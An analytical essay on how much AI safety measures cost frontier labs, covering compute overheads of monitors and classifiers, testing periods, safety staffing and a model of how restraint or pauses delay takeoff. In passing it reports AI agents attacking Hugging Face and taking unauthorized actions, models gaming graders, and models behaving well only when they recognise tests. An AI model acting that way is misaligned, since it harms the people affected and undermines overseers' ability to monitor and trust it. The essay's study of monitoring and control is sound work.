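The effect of a development tax depends on where the lab finds the resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines this for compute. Taking chips from capability research delays every capability, while taking them from customers reduces service without delaying any. In the paper's main scenario, a lab can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability by giving customers 11.5 percent less service. Also cutting capability research lowers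 that probability by less than one additional percentage point.

The 51 and 75 percent probabilities come from a scenario, so the first is no more reliable than the second. Whether a lab should take extra safety compute from serving customers or from capability research also depends on how it uses its chips. The paper cites a frontier lab whose figures for 2026 imply that serving paying customers took no more than 27 percent of its compute spending. At that level, the lab gives up less by taking the compute from capability research, because losing a small part of such a large research budget delays it little. The case for taking safety compute from research, and accepting the delay, therefore gets stronger as a lab spends more on research.

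### What the published measurements show

The human-feedback training that turned GPT-3 into a usable assistant took little computing power compared with pretraining. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reports 60 petaflop/s-days for this stage on the largest model, or 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second.) The training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text back in. The 1.6 percent figure is now out of date, because labs spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2022, and much of that spending goes to making models more capable.

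Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with things like chemical weapons. In tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in January 2025, they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A year later Anthropic published a successor, in which a detector that uses little compute screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, and only suspicious conversations go to a larger classifier. This cut the extra compute to about 1 percent, and the system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

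In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to handle harmful requests safely, and measured how much reasoning ability it lost. One set of training examples, which kept the model's habit of reasoning before it answers, roughly halved its harmful answers and lowered its accuracy on reasoning tests by 7 percentage points. Another set, which taught it to refuse almost immediately, removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points.

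No lab could sell a model that had lost 31 points. But Huang and colleagues gave a finished research model a short extra round of training on a small dataset, whereas frontier labs can spread safety training over a much longer process and correct the damage as they go. The result shows how much performance a model can lose from crude safety training, but it is a poor guide to the losses at OpenAI or Anthropic.

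The largest recent figure is for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches models during training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute and read the model's reasoning and actions. If an investigator finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

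OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model has to produce answers before training can reward them.

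The 20 percent overhead applies only to the inference OpenAI monitors, not to all of its compute. Heath (2026) makes this point in *Will Anthropic slow down?* but still calls the overhead a substantial compute tax. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI hasn't said how much of its compute it monitors and that it won't pass the cost on to customers. If monitored inference were a quarter of the lab's compute, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total, and if it were half, 10 percent.

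Monitoring can also interrupt people's work. Anthropic screens every action its research and engineering agents take before they carry it out. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time, so the total of more than 21,000 blocked decisions averaged less than one per agent that month. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. The interruptions therefore took very little of Anthropic's time, though these figures leave out the compute that the screening uses.

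| Measure | Model and date | Measured cost | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.6% of pretraining compute | the lab's training budget |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025 | 23.7% more compute to run the model | customers |
| Safety training after reasoning training | open 32-billion-parameter model, March 2025 | 7 to 31 points of accuracy | anyone using the model |
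| Successor to Constitutional Classifiers | Claude models, January 2026 | about 1% more compute to run the model | customers |
| Monitoring of training and testing | GPT-5.6 Sol and above, August 2026 | about 20% of the inference compute monitored | research |
| Screening of agents' actions | agents inside Anthropic, August 2026 | 1 in 47,000 decisions blocked | research |

These percentages are shares of different totals, so they can't be meaningfully added. Of the measures in the table that take computing power, OpenAI's monitoring affects frontier development most directly, because it uses chips that could otherwise train the next model.

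The company has since extended similar monitoring to customers. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all outside use of the model with tools, but gives no number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks will sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

### How long labs test before release

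People compare later models with GPT-4, which OpenAI worked on for six months before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024, according to The Washington Post, OpenAI ran the main safety tests of GPT-4o in one week to meet its launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, another OpenAI model. METR had about three weeks with it.

Testing has become more efficient, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had automated much of the process. A lab that releases several related models a year can also reuse tests. But automated tests mostly find problems that people already know to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

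The waits grew longer again in 2026, at least for the models that most worried their makers. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. On 1 September, 25 days later, it said its safeguards were sufficient for release.

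| Model | Released | Stated or reported period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | one week for the main safety tests |
| o3 | April 2025 | under a week for some testers, about three weeks for METR |
| Mythos | June 2026 | held back for about four months |
| Astra | September 2026 | 25 days from the first warning to clearance for release |

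The periods aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4's includes ordinary polishing, GPT-4o's covers a single round of tests, and Astra's 25 days exclude any testing before 7 August. The fall from months to days and the partial recovery are too large to result from different definitions alone, but the figures aren't consistent enough to establish a reliable trend.

Nearly all of this time delayed customers' access to models, not research. In one exception, described in Amodei's November essay, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

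The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic only a little. If METR's central guesses are right, AI assistance accounts for about 40 percent of the company's current pace. If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every three months, the wait applies about 15 percent of the time, so even if researchers had no AI at all during those weeks, the company would lose about 6 percent of its pace. The loss is much smaller because researchers keep the previous model. With a 90-day wait on the same schedule, they would always be one model behind.

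### How much compute goes to safety

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, Soni reports. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted any compute that served safety and capability equally as capability compute. The company also notes, according to Business Today, that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, so a share of compute can understate the effort.

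One week is a small sample, and the company chose it. The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, not of all compute. If research takes half to three quarters of a lab's chips, that is 3 to 4.5 percent of the total, below the 5 percent that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes for a lab at full speed.

The sum in dollars is still large. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If the July shares had applied all year, roughly $220 million to $330 million of the computing spending would have gone to safety research.

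Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated on a slower pace. So the resources it now gives to safety work depend at least partly on competition, as well as on its view of how much of that work is worth doing.

OpenAI promised its alignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That is less generous than it sounds beside Anthropic's 6 percent. If a lab's stock of compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending did from 2024 to 2025, it is 23 times as large after four years, and a fifth of the original stock is less than 1 percent of the total. To keep pace with growth, a promise has to be a share of current compute. OpenAI reportedly didn't deliver even the fixed amount it had promised.

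Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that labs should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use, but no lab has reported spending close to that share.

### How many people work on it

Labs publish even less about safety staff. Kokotajlo estimated that roughly 30 people at OpenAI worked on the safety of very advanced AI before the departures of 2024, which would have been less than 3 percent of the company's workforce of a little over 1,000. The estimate leaves out people who worked on more ordinary problems, such as preventing misuse.

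In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). They made up nearly 3 percent of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed a month later. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

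Moving product engineers to safeguard and security work mostly delays products. But Anthropic also gave this work to its pretraining researchers, who would otherwise have been preparing the next model. A lab has few people who can do pretraining research, so diverting them for a month may delay frontier models more than diverting the larger number of product engineers does.

### What Anthropic told investors

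Anthropic treats safety as a business cost in the draft prospectus for its share offering, but doesn't say how much it spends on it. Wang and Soni (2026), who saw the draft, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that the company describes its safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and says it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It calls the returns on safety spending unclear. It also says that staying at the frontier inherently involves a steady series of overlapping releases.

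In the risk factors of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The company had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

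Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers think safety could make it fall behind, but gives little indication of how far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thinks the filing errs the other way, by playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. He also notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI, which leaves little room for safety measures that slow that work.

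Heath wrote in August that he would have expected a strong market reaction if OpenAI had been a public company when it paused training. Anthropic was public when it announced its six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, and its shares closed up 15.9 percent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it isn't clear what the delay contributed, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a belief among investors that losing six weeks of training would do serious damage.

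### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

The best-known argument that safety measures cost little comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race With China* (2025). He looked at the rules American legislators and safety advocates were then proposing, such as publishing a safety policy and testing models for dangerous abilities. The leading labs already did most of this voluntarily.

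Alexander estimated that testing might add 0.1 percent to the cost of training a model. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure of about 1 percent. He estimated that America had roughly ten times as much compute as China. A 1 percent cost would reduce that to 9.9 times, which could hardly decide a race. He also doubted that China was racing to build the most advanced AI. He thought it was following closely behind and concentrating on applications. He argued that a government that expected superhuman AI within five years wouldn't push its companies towards inferior Chinese chips.

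The essayist Rohit Krishnan was willing to accept an insider's estimate that the extra cost was 1 or 2 percent, but he rejected what Alexander inferred from it. The estimate is calculated as if a lab could buy safety work separately, by hiring evaluators and letting them run their tests. Krishnan argued that no organisation works like that, because approvals and meetings delay everybody's next experiment. Safety rules therefore slow a lab in a way that a percentage of its budget doesn't measure.

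Alexander answered that he had multiplied his estimate by ten to cover this friction, and that adding more would count it twice. He also thought skipping the rules risked much more than it gained, since it would make a lab 1 or 2 percent faster and add to the risk of a catastrophe. Krishnan replied that this argument holds only if the proposed rules reduce the danger, which he doubted.

They disagree mainly about whether safety work happens alongside research or delays it. If a lab runs experiments in two-week rounds and each round has to wait a day for approval, the lab loses a fifteenth of its time, about 7 percent, even if the approval costs no money. A two-week test before a release doesn't delay research if the researchers have already started on the next model.

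Most of the rules Alexander defended apply once per model, so his 1 percent figure is plausible for them. Krishnan's argument fits rules that apply to every experiment, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence that such rules can slow research substantially. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI reported that in mid-August many of the workloads involving Astra were still waiting for stricter security.

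No law required any of that, and OpenAI was repairing its defences after a serious failure, which costs more than building them in from the start. Alexander's estimate was meant to cover only the cost of certain laws, so the episode doesn't refute it, but it does show that a lab can face other kinds of safety costs.

Safety measures also look like a bigger burden when the American lead is measured in time rather than chips. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead, while a 1 percent cost would barely reduce a tenfold advantage in chips. Someone who worries about China therefore has much more reason to object to pauses than to testing rules.

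Fixed safety costs also take up a larger share of a small lab's budget. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, names fixed upfront costs as one reason labs do too little safety research. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year would have been less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, but it would be 10 percent for a start-up that spends $200 million. Rules that impose such costs can therefore change who competes at the frontier more than how fast the leaders move.

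Trout's other reason is that competitors also benefit. Anthropic paid for the research showing that a detector that uses little computing power can do most of what a much more demanding classifier does, and any lab that reads the paper can now use the idea. The lab that goes first pays more than its share, so its costs overstate what the same measure would cost the industry.

### When safety work improves the product

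Human-feedback training is hard to call a tax, because users liked the results so much that a company with no interest in safety would have adopted it anyway. In Leike's terms, its development tax was 1.6 percent of pretraining compute, but its performance tax was negative, because the training made models better at most of what customers wanted.

A lot of current safety work also has commercial value. OpenAI's plan for safer training includes stopping models from earning rewards without doing the task, as when they exploit a flaw in the program that grades them. A coding agent that does this in training may also give customers code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Fixing the problem makes the agent safer and easier to sell. Protecting model weights from theft is a safety measure that also protects a company's most valuable property.

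The cost of safety is the difference between what a lab does and what it would do if it cared only about profit. Nobody can observe the second case, so any estimate depends on how accountants classify work that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic counted such work as capability and arrived at a safety share of 6 percent. A company that wanted to look responsible could count it as safety and report a much larger share without changing what anyone does.

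*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that giving safety research a fixed share of computing power is a fairly good policy even if nobody yet knows how well that research works, but less so if the research also advances capability. In that case, a lab could meet a required minimum share with projects that improve its models and bring the next one forward. Regulators would need to tell safety research from capability research, which is much harder than counting chips.

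Anthropic told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. If so, some safety spending pays for itself and even finances more chips. But the company also said the returns on that spending are unclear. The measures with the least commercial value, such as waiting before using a new model in research, are also the most likely to slow frontier AI development.

### Why stronger systems may cost more to make safe

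Anthropic's classifiers became more than 20 times cheaper to run in about a year, which suggests the cost of a given safeguard falls quickly once engineers work on it. Total spending can still rise, because stronger models need more safeguards. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it thought riskiest. By September 2026 it was monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, inside the company and for customers.

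Testing may also become more expensive. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that models' potential awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testers have to build situations that it can't distinguish from real work, or study its internal activity, both of which are harder than asking it a list of questions.

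The strongest security measures would take time as well as money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection against theft. The highest is meant to stop the most capable governments even when they make stealing the weights a top priority. RAND judged that no company could reach that level with the technology of the time, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies. A lab that decided it couldn't safely train its next model without that protection would have to wait for someone to invent the necessary technology, and money and chips would shorten the wait only up to a point.

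A similar problem could arise with alignment. OpenAI now wants stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout its training. As long as researchers know how to get that evidence, gathering it takes some compute and a few weeks. If nobody can produce it for a later model, the lab must either go ahead without it or stop, which is the worst case Christiano described.

OpenAI thinks models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, so that protection improves along with capability. Anthropic's figures slightly support this, since safety's share of compute is twice as large in research done by AI as in the company's research overall. But a lab that relies on models to check other models also has to establish that the checkers are trustworthy, which is part of the problem it is trying to solve.

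Anthropic's scaling policy suggests that the company doesn't expect the necessary safety measures to stay cheap. Since its third version, the policy has listed the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself separately from those it thinks the whole industry would need as models improve. The company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If all the safeguards cost only 1 percent of a training budget, a company with Anthropic's revenue could adopt them all and would have had little reason to keep two lists.

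## How much a lab's restraint delays the result

A lab that moves chips out of capability research slows down, but the length of the delay in reaching its goal depends on how fast its chip supply is growing. Gan (2026) derives a formula for this delay in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same model in two other papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model follows a single lab through the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts.

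### From the pace to the arrival date

The lab's pace follows the formula discussed earlier:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

As before, *K* is the lab's compute, *x* its research share, *φ(F)* the research productivity of its current model and *ε* the elasticity, or how strongly the pace responds to research compute. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and *t* is time in months. The equation represents recursive self-improvement by making research productivity rise as models improve.

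Gan assumes that compute grows exponentially from its starting level *K₀* at a rate *g*, whatever the lab uses it for, so that *K = K₀e^{gt}*.

To find the arrival date, divide both sides by *φ(F)*. Everything about capability is then on the left and everything about time on the right:

$$\frac{dF}{\phi(F)} = (xK_0)^{\varepsilon}\,e^{\gamma t}\,dt, \qquad \gamma = \varepsilon g$$

The rate *γ* is how fast the lab's research capacity, *(xK)^ε*, grows. Adding up both sides from the start to the arrival date *T* gives

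$$\int_0^1 \frac{dF}{\phi(F)} = (xK_0)^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{e^{\gamma T}-1}{\gamma}$$

The left side is the total amount of research that the lab has to do. A cautious lab and a bold one face the same total, because it depends only on the technology. If a lab with research share *x₀* arrives at *T₀*, the arrival date for any other constant share *x* therefore follows from

$$e^{\gamma T} = 1 + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\gamma T_0}-1\right)$$

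Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra, then reviewed it. The steps are short enough to check by hand.

Research productivity no longer appears in the formula, so once *T₀* is known, the delay from a smaller research share doesn't depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. A lab that slows down does wait longer for the better models that would have helped it, but both labs get the same help at each level of capability, and *T₀* already includes that help.

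### The 18-month scenario

In Gan's baseline, a lab that gives half its compute to capability research gets through the takeoff period in 18 months. Its compute doubles every six months and the elasticity is one half, so its research capacity doubles every 12 months and *e^{γt}* equals *2^{t/12}*. If the lab cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent,

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{2}\,\left(2^{18/12}-1\right) \approx 3.586$$

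and *T* is 22.1 months. Giving up half its research compute delays the lab by 4.1 months.

If compute weren't growing, the drop to 71 percent of the former pace would stretch an 18-month takeoff to 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months. Growth in compute removes almost half of that delay, because the slower lab does the last and largest portion of its research later, when it has more chips. At month 22 it has nearly 13 times as much compute as it started with, and the quarter it uses for research is four-fifths of the research compute that the full-speed lab had when it finished.

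*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* extends this reasoning to a lab that starts a full year late. The lab then has four times as much compute as it would have had on time, so it can follow the full-speed path exactly, staying one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

The 18-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. The group gives the figure "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be. The takeoff period begins with the Automated Coder, which the group describes as the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

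Gan assumed most of the other numbers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but calls this a fast case. The papers also assume that research productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period. Together with the growth in research capacity, this makes progress 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The full-speed lab needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and three more to finish.

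Because of this shape, most of the delay comes early. For the lab that halves its research share, 3.7 of the 4.1 months have accumulated by the halfway point. The AI Futures Project criticizes any fixed limit on research compute for the same reason, since most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research.

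### Restraint against a shortage of chips

Gan's papers don't compare a lab's restraint with a slowdown in the supply of chips, but the same equation makes it possible. By the earlier calculation, halving the growth of compute moves arrival to 22.5 months, slightly later than halving the research share does. A complete freeze would have a much larger effect. In 18 months, the full-speed lab does as much research as it could have done in 31.7 months with the chips it had on the first day:

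$$\frac{2^{18/12}-1}{\gamma} \approx 31.7, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\ln 2}{12}$$

If compute stopped growing at the start of the takeoff period, the lab would therefore arrive after 31.7 months.

| Change at the start of the takeoff period | Arrival (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 0 |
| Research share cut from 50 to 45 percent | 18.6 | 0.6 |
| Research share cut to 40 percent | 19.3 | 1.3 |
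| Research share cut to 25 percent | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| Compute growth halved | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Research share cut to 10 percent | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| Compute frozen | 31.7 | 13.7 |
| Research share cut to 5 percent | 33.1 | 15.1 |

A lab would have to cut its research share to about 6 percent, giving up seven-eighths of its capability research, to delay itself as much as a complete freeze on new chips would. Only the ratio of the new share to the old one matters, so a lab that started at 80 percent and took the same 18 months would have to cut to about 10 percent.

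A lab is unlikely to make such a cut on its own, but a government could impose one. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators might require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that some of the safety work would also advance capability, which would be equivalent to spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. On those assumptions, Gan's equation gives a delay of about ten months, or 15 months if safety work contributed nothing to capability.

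The safety measures that labs have adopted are much closer to the top of the table. If OpenAI's monitoring took 5 to 10 percent of its total compute, as in the earlier examples, and all of it came from the 50 percent used for research, it would delay arrival by 0.6 to 1.3 months. Around the baseline, each percentage point of compute that a lab takes from capability research delays arrival by a little over three days.

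#### When chips are scarce, restraint costs more time

A cautious lab catches up because new chips keep arriving, so a chip shortage lengthens the delay its caution causes. Halving the research share would add 6.2 months if compute doubled every 12 months, compared with 4.1 in Gan's baseline, and 13.1 months if compute were frozen. OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.2-fold a year, doubling about every ten and a half months, which is closer to the 12-month case than to Gan's baseline.

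People who expect longer lead times for data centres and chip factories therefore have reason to think that lab policy will matter more in future. In this equation, the effect of culture depends on inputs, though the two usually appear as rival explanations.

#### Delays that don't involve compute

The pace changes in proportion to researchers' productivity, not its square root. The lab in the earlier example loses a fifteenth of its time to approvals and so arrives 0.8 months late, a longer delay than if it gave a tenth of its research compute to safety. A lab whose habits make its research 20 percent more productive arrives two months early.

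Rules about which models researchers may use could have a still larger effect. Suppose a lab never used anything better than its first Automated Coder for research, so that research productivity stayed at its starting level instead of rising tenfold. The lab would then reach the end in 30 months, a year later than it otherwise would. Moving compute away from research would cause the same delay if the lab cut research's share to 7.7 percent.

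The AI Futures Project proposes a milder version, in which companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. It points out that this rule would hold companies back little if AI does not speed up research much, so people who doubt a large speedup have less reason to object. Unlike the delay from a smaller research share, the delay from this rule depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the tenfold figure is only an assumption.

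### What a pause costs

A lab that stops all capability research for a while and then resumes at its old share has to make up the research it missed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an exact formula for this. In the baseline, if the halt begins at month *p* and lasts *d* months, the lab arrives at the *T* that satisfies

$$2^{T/12} = 2^{18/12} + 2^{p/12}\left(2^{d/12}-1\right)$$

A six-week halt lasts 1.38 months, so *2^{d/12} − 1* is 0.083. If the halt comes at the start, the right side of the equation is 2.911 and the lab arrives after 18.5 months, half a month late. If it comes at month 12, the lab misses twice as much research and arrives one month late.

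During a halt, the lab misses the research it could have done at that time, but it makes up the work at the end, when its capacity is higher. The delay is therefore shorter than the halt, unless the halt comes just before the finish. At the start, the lab's research capacity is 35 percent of what it will be at month 18, so each week of halt delays the result by about two and a half days. By month 12, capacity has reached 71 percent of the month-18 level, and each week of halt delays the result by about five days.

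Halting all capability research for six weeks at the start delays the result about as much as permanently cutting research's share of a company's chips from 50 to 46 percent, though the pause looks far more drastic and attracts far more attention.

Longer halts follow the same pattern. A lab that stops for a whole year at the start finishes only 5.2 months late, because it resumes with four times as much compute and covers in 11 months what would have taken 18. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement leaves a lot of compute unused for capability research, the takeoff could be very fast once the agreement ends.

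The length of the delay also depends on the milestone. After the year-long halt, the first improvement in capability comes a full year late, the halfway point six months late, and the end five months late. A rival close behind could overtake the lab during the initial year-long delay, even though most of that delay later disappears. Gan's papers therefore count a year-long pause as using up a full year of a lab's lead.

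A pause delays a lab less than the formula implies, because real pauses have usually stopped only part of a lab's research. Anthropic reportedly postponed pretraining by six weeks, but it could still run experiments and improve its existing models. The AI Futures Project expects that even under a complete ban on frontier training, companies would find workarounds, such as generating training data in advance, and their staff would keep making models cheaper to run.

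But the formula assumes research returns to full speed the day the halt ends. A lab that has to rebuild its training systems or loses staff during the pause would fall further behind.

The halts of 2026 also came before the takeoff period, if the AI Futures Project is right about when that period begins. Gan's equation doesn't cover that earlier time. If the equation did hold then, and compute grew at the same rate, a six-week halt one year before the takeoff period began would delay its end by about a week.

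### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

Gan chose an elasticity of one half as an illustration and didn't estimate it from any lab's records. The 18-month length of the full-speed takeoff period is also uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months, but 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The next table repeats the main comparisons with other values, changing only the elasticity or the length of that period in each row.

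| Assumption | Research share halved | Compute growth halved | Compute frozen | Six-week halt at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.1 months | 4.5 | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| Elasticity of one quarter | 2.6 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Elasticity of one | 5.4 | 8.0 | 42.6 | 0.2 |
| Takeoff period of 9 months | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 5.4 | 16.1 | 85.2 | 0.2 |

The delay from halving the research share varies by only about a factor of two across the table, while the delay from freezing compute varies by a factor of 30. Halving the research share causes a delay of at most six months for any elasticity, but the delay from a freeze has no upper limit.

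Which of the two delays a lab more also depends on the length of the takeoff. In a nine-month takeoff, halving the research share delays a lab by more than twice as much as halving the growth of its compute. In a three-year takeoff, slower compute growth delays it by three times as much as the smaller share. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff should therefore give more weight to labs' decisions, and someone who expects a gradual one should give more weight to chips.

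The shorter period also helps explain why the delays here are so much shorter than the four-year delay in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. That forecast covers most of a decade and excludes AI that does research, while Gan covers a year and a half, starting when AI can already do much of that work.

By contrast, a six-week pause at the start delays the result less when research depends more strongly on compute, because the lab's later capacity is so much greater than what it had during the pause. Even when research depends entirely on compute, a brief early pause delays the result by about a week.

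#### When a slower lab buys fewer chips

In all of these calculations, compute grows at the same rate whether the lab hurries or not. Gan acknowledges this as a limit of the model. If a lab that slows down earns less and so buys fewer chips, its restraint delays the result by more than the equation shows.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* argues that the effect would come too late to matter during takeoff. Anthropic says it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. A lab that slowed down and wanted fewer chips would still receive those it had already ordered. This argument is good if takeoff lasts 18 months but weak if it lasts several years.

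The AI Futures Project gives another reason revenue might hold up, which is that a lab can move chips from research to serving paying customers. For a few months the lab might even earn more. But customers who want the best model would leave if a rival had a better one, and investors buy shares in a frontier lab partly because they expect it to stay at the frontier. Compute moved to safety research instead brings in no direct revenue.

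*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* mentions that a lab could shorten the delay by buying more chips if a regulator limits the fraction of compute it may use for capability research. If that fraction were halved, the lab would need to double its compute to get its old speed back.

The possible loss is larger than the possible gain. If halving the research share also halved the growth of the lab's compute from the first day, the lab would arrive after 28.7 months, 10.7 months late instead of 4.1. This is an extreme case because labs order their chips far ahead. Still, it suggests that a cautious policy could delay a lab more by reducing the chips it can afford than by reducing its research.

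## Why competing labs do not choose their speed alone

The delays calculated so far are for a single lab. If that lab finishes four months late, a rival may still finish on time, in which case the date of the first such AI doesn't change. A lab that expects to lose its position to a rival will also accept less testing and waiting than its own researchers might like.

### How much safety a racing team gives up

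*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the problem with a model simple enough to work through by hand. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount, which is an alignment tax in its simplest form.

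A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. The teams are then in identical positions, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *se*, so the gain is *δse*/*μ*. The cost is *δ*/*n*, because the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway and is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster when it does. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

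$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With full enmity and *μ* = 1, two teams take half the possible precautions and five teams take a fifth. The chance of disaster goes from 50 to 80 percent, although nobody has become more reckless.

Culture can enter this formula through *e*, the enmity between teams, since teams that are less bothered by losing keep more of their safety precautions. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely with two teams, but with five it only lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. Because the model gives every team the same *e*, lowering it means changing the culture of the whole industry, which one lab can't do alone.

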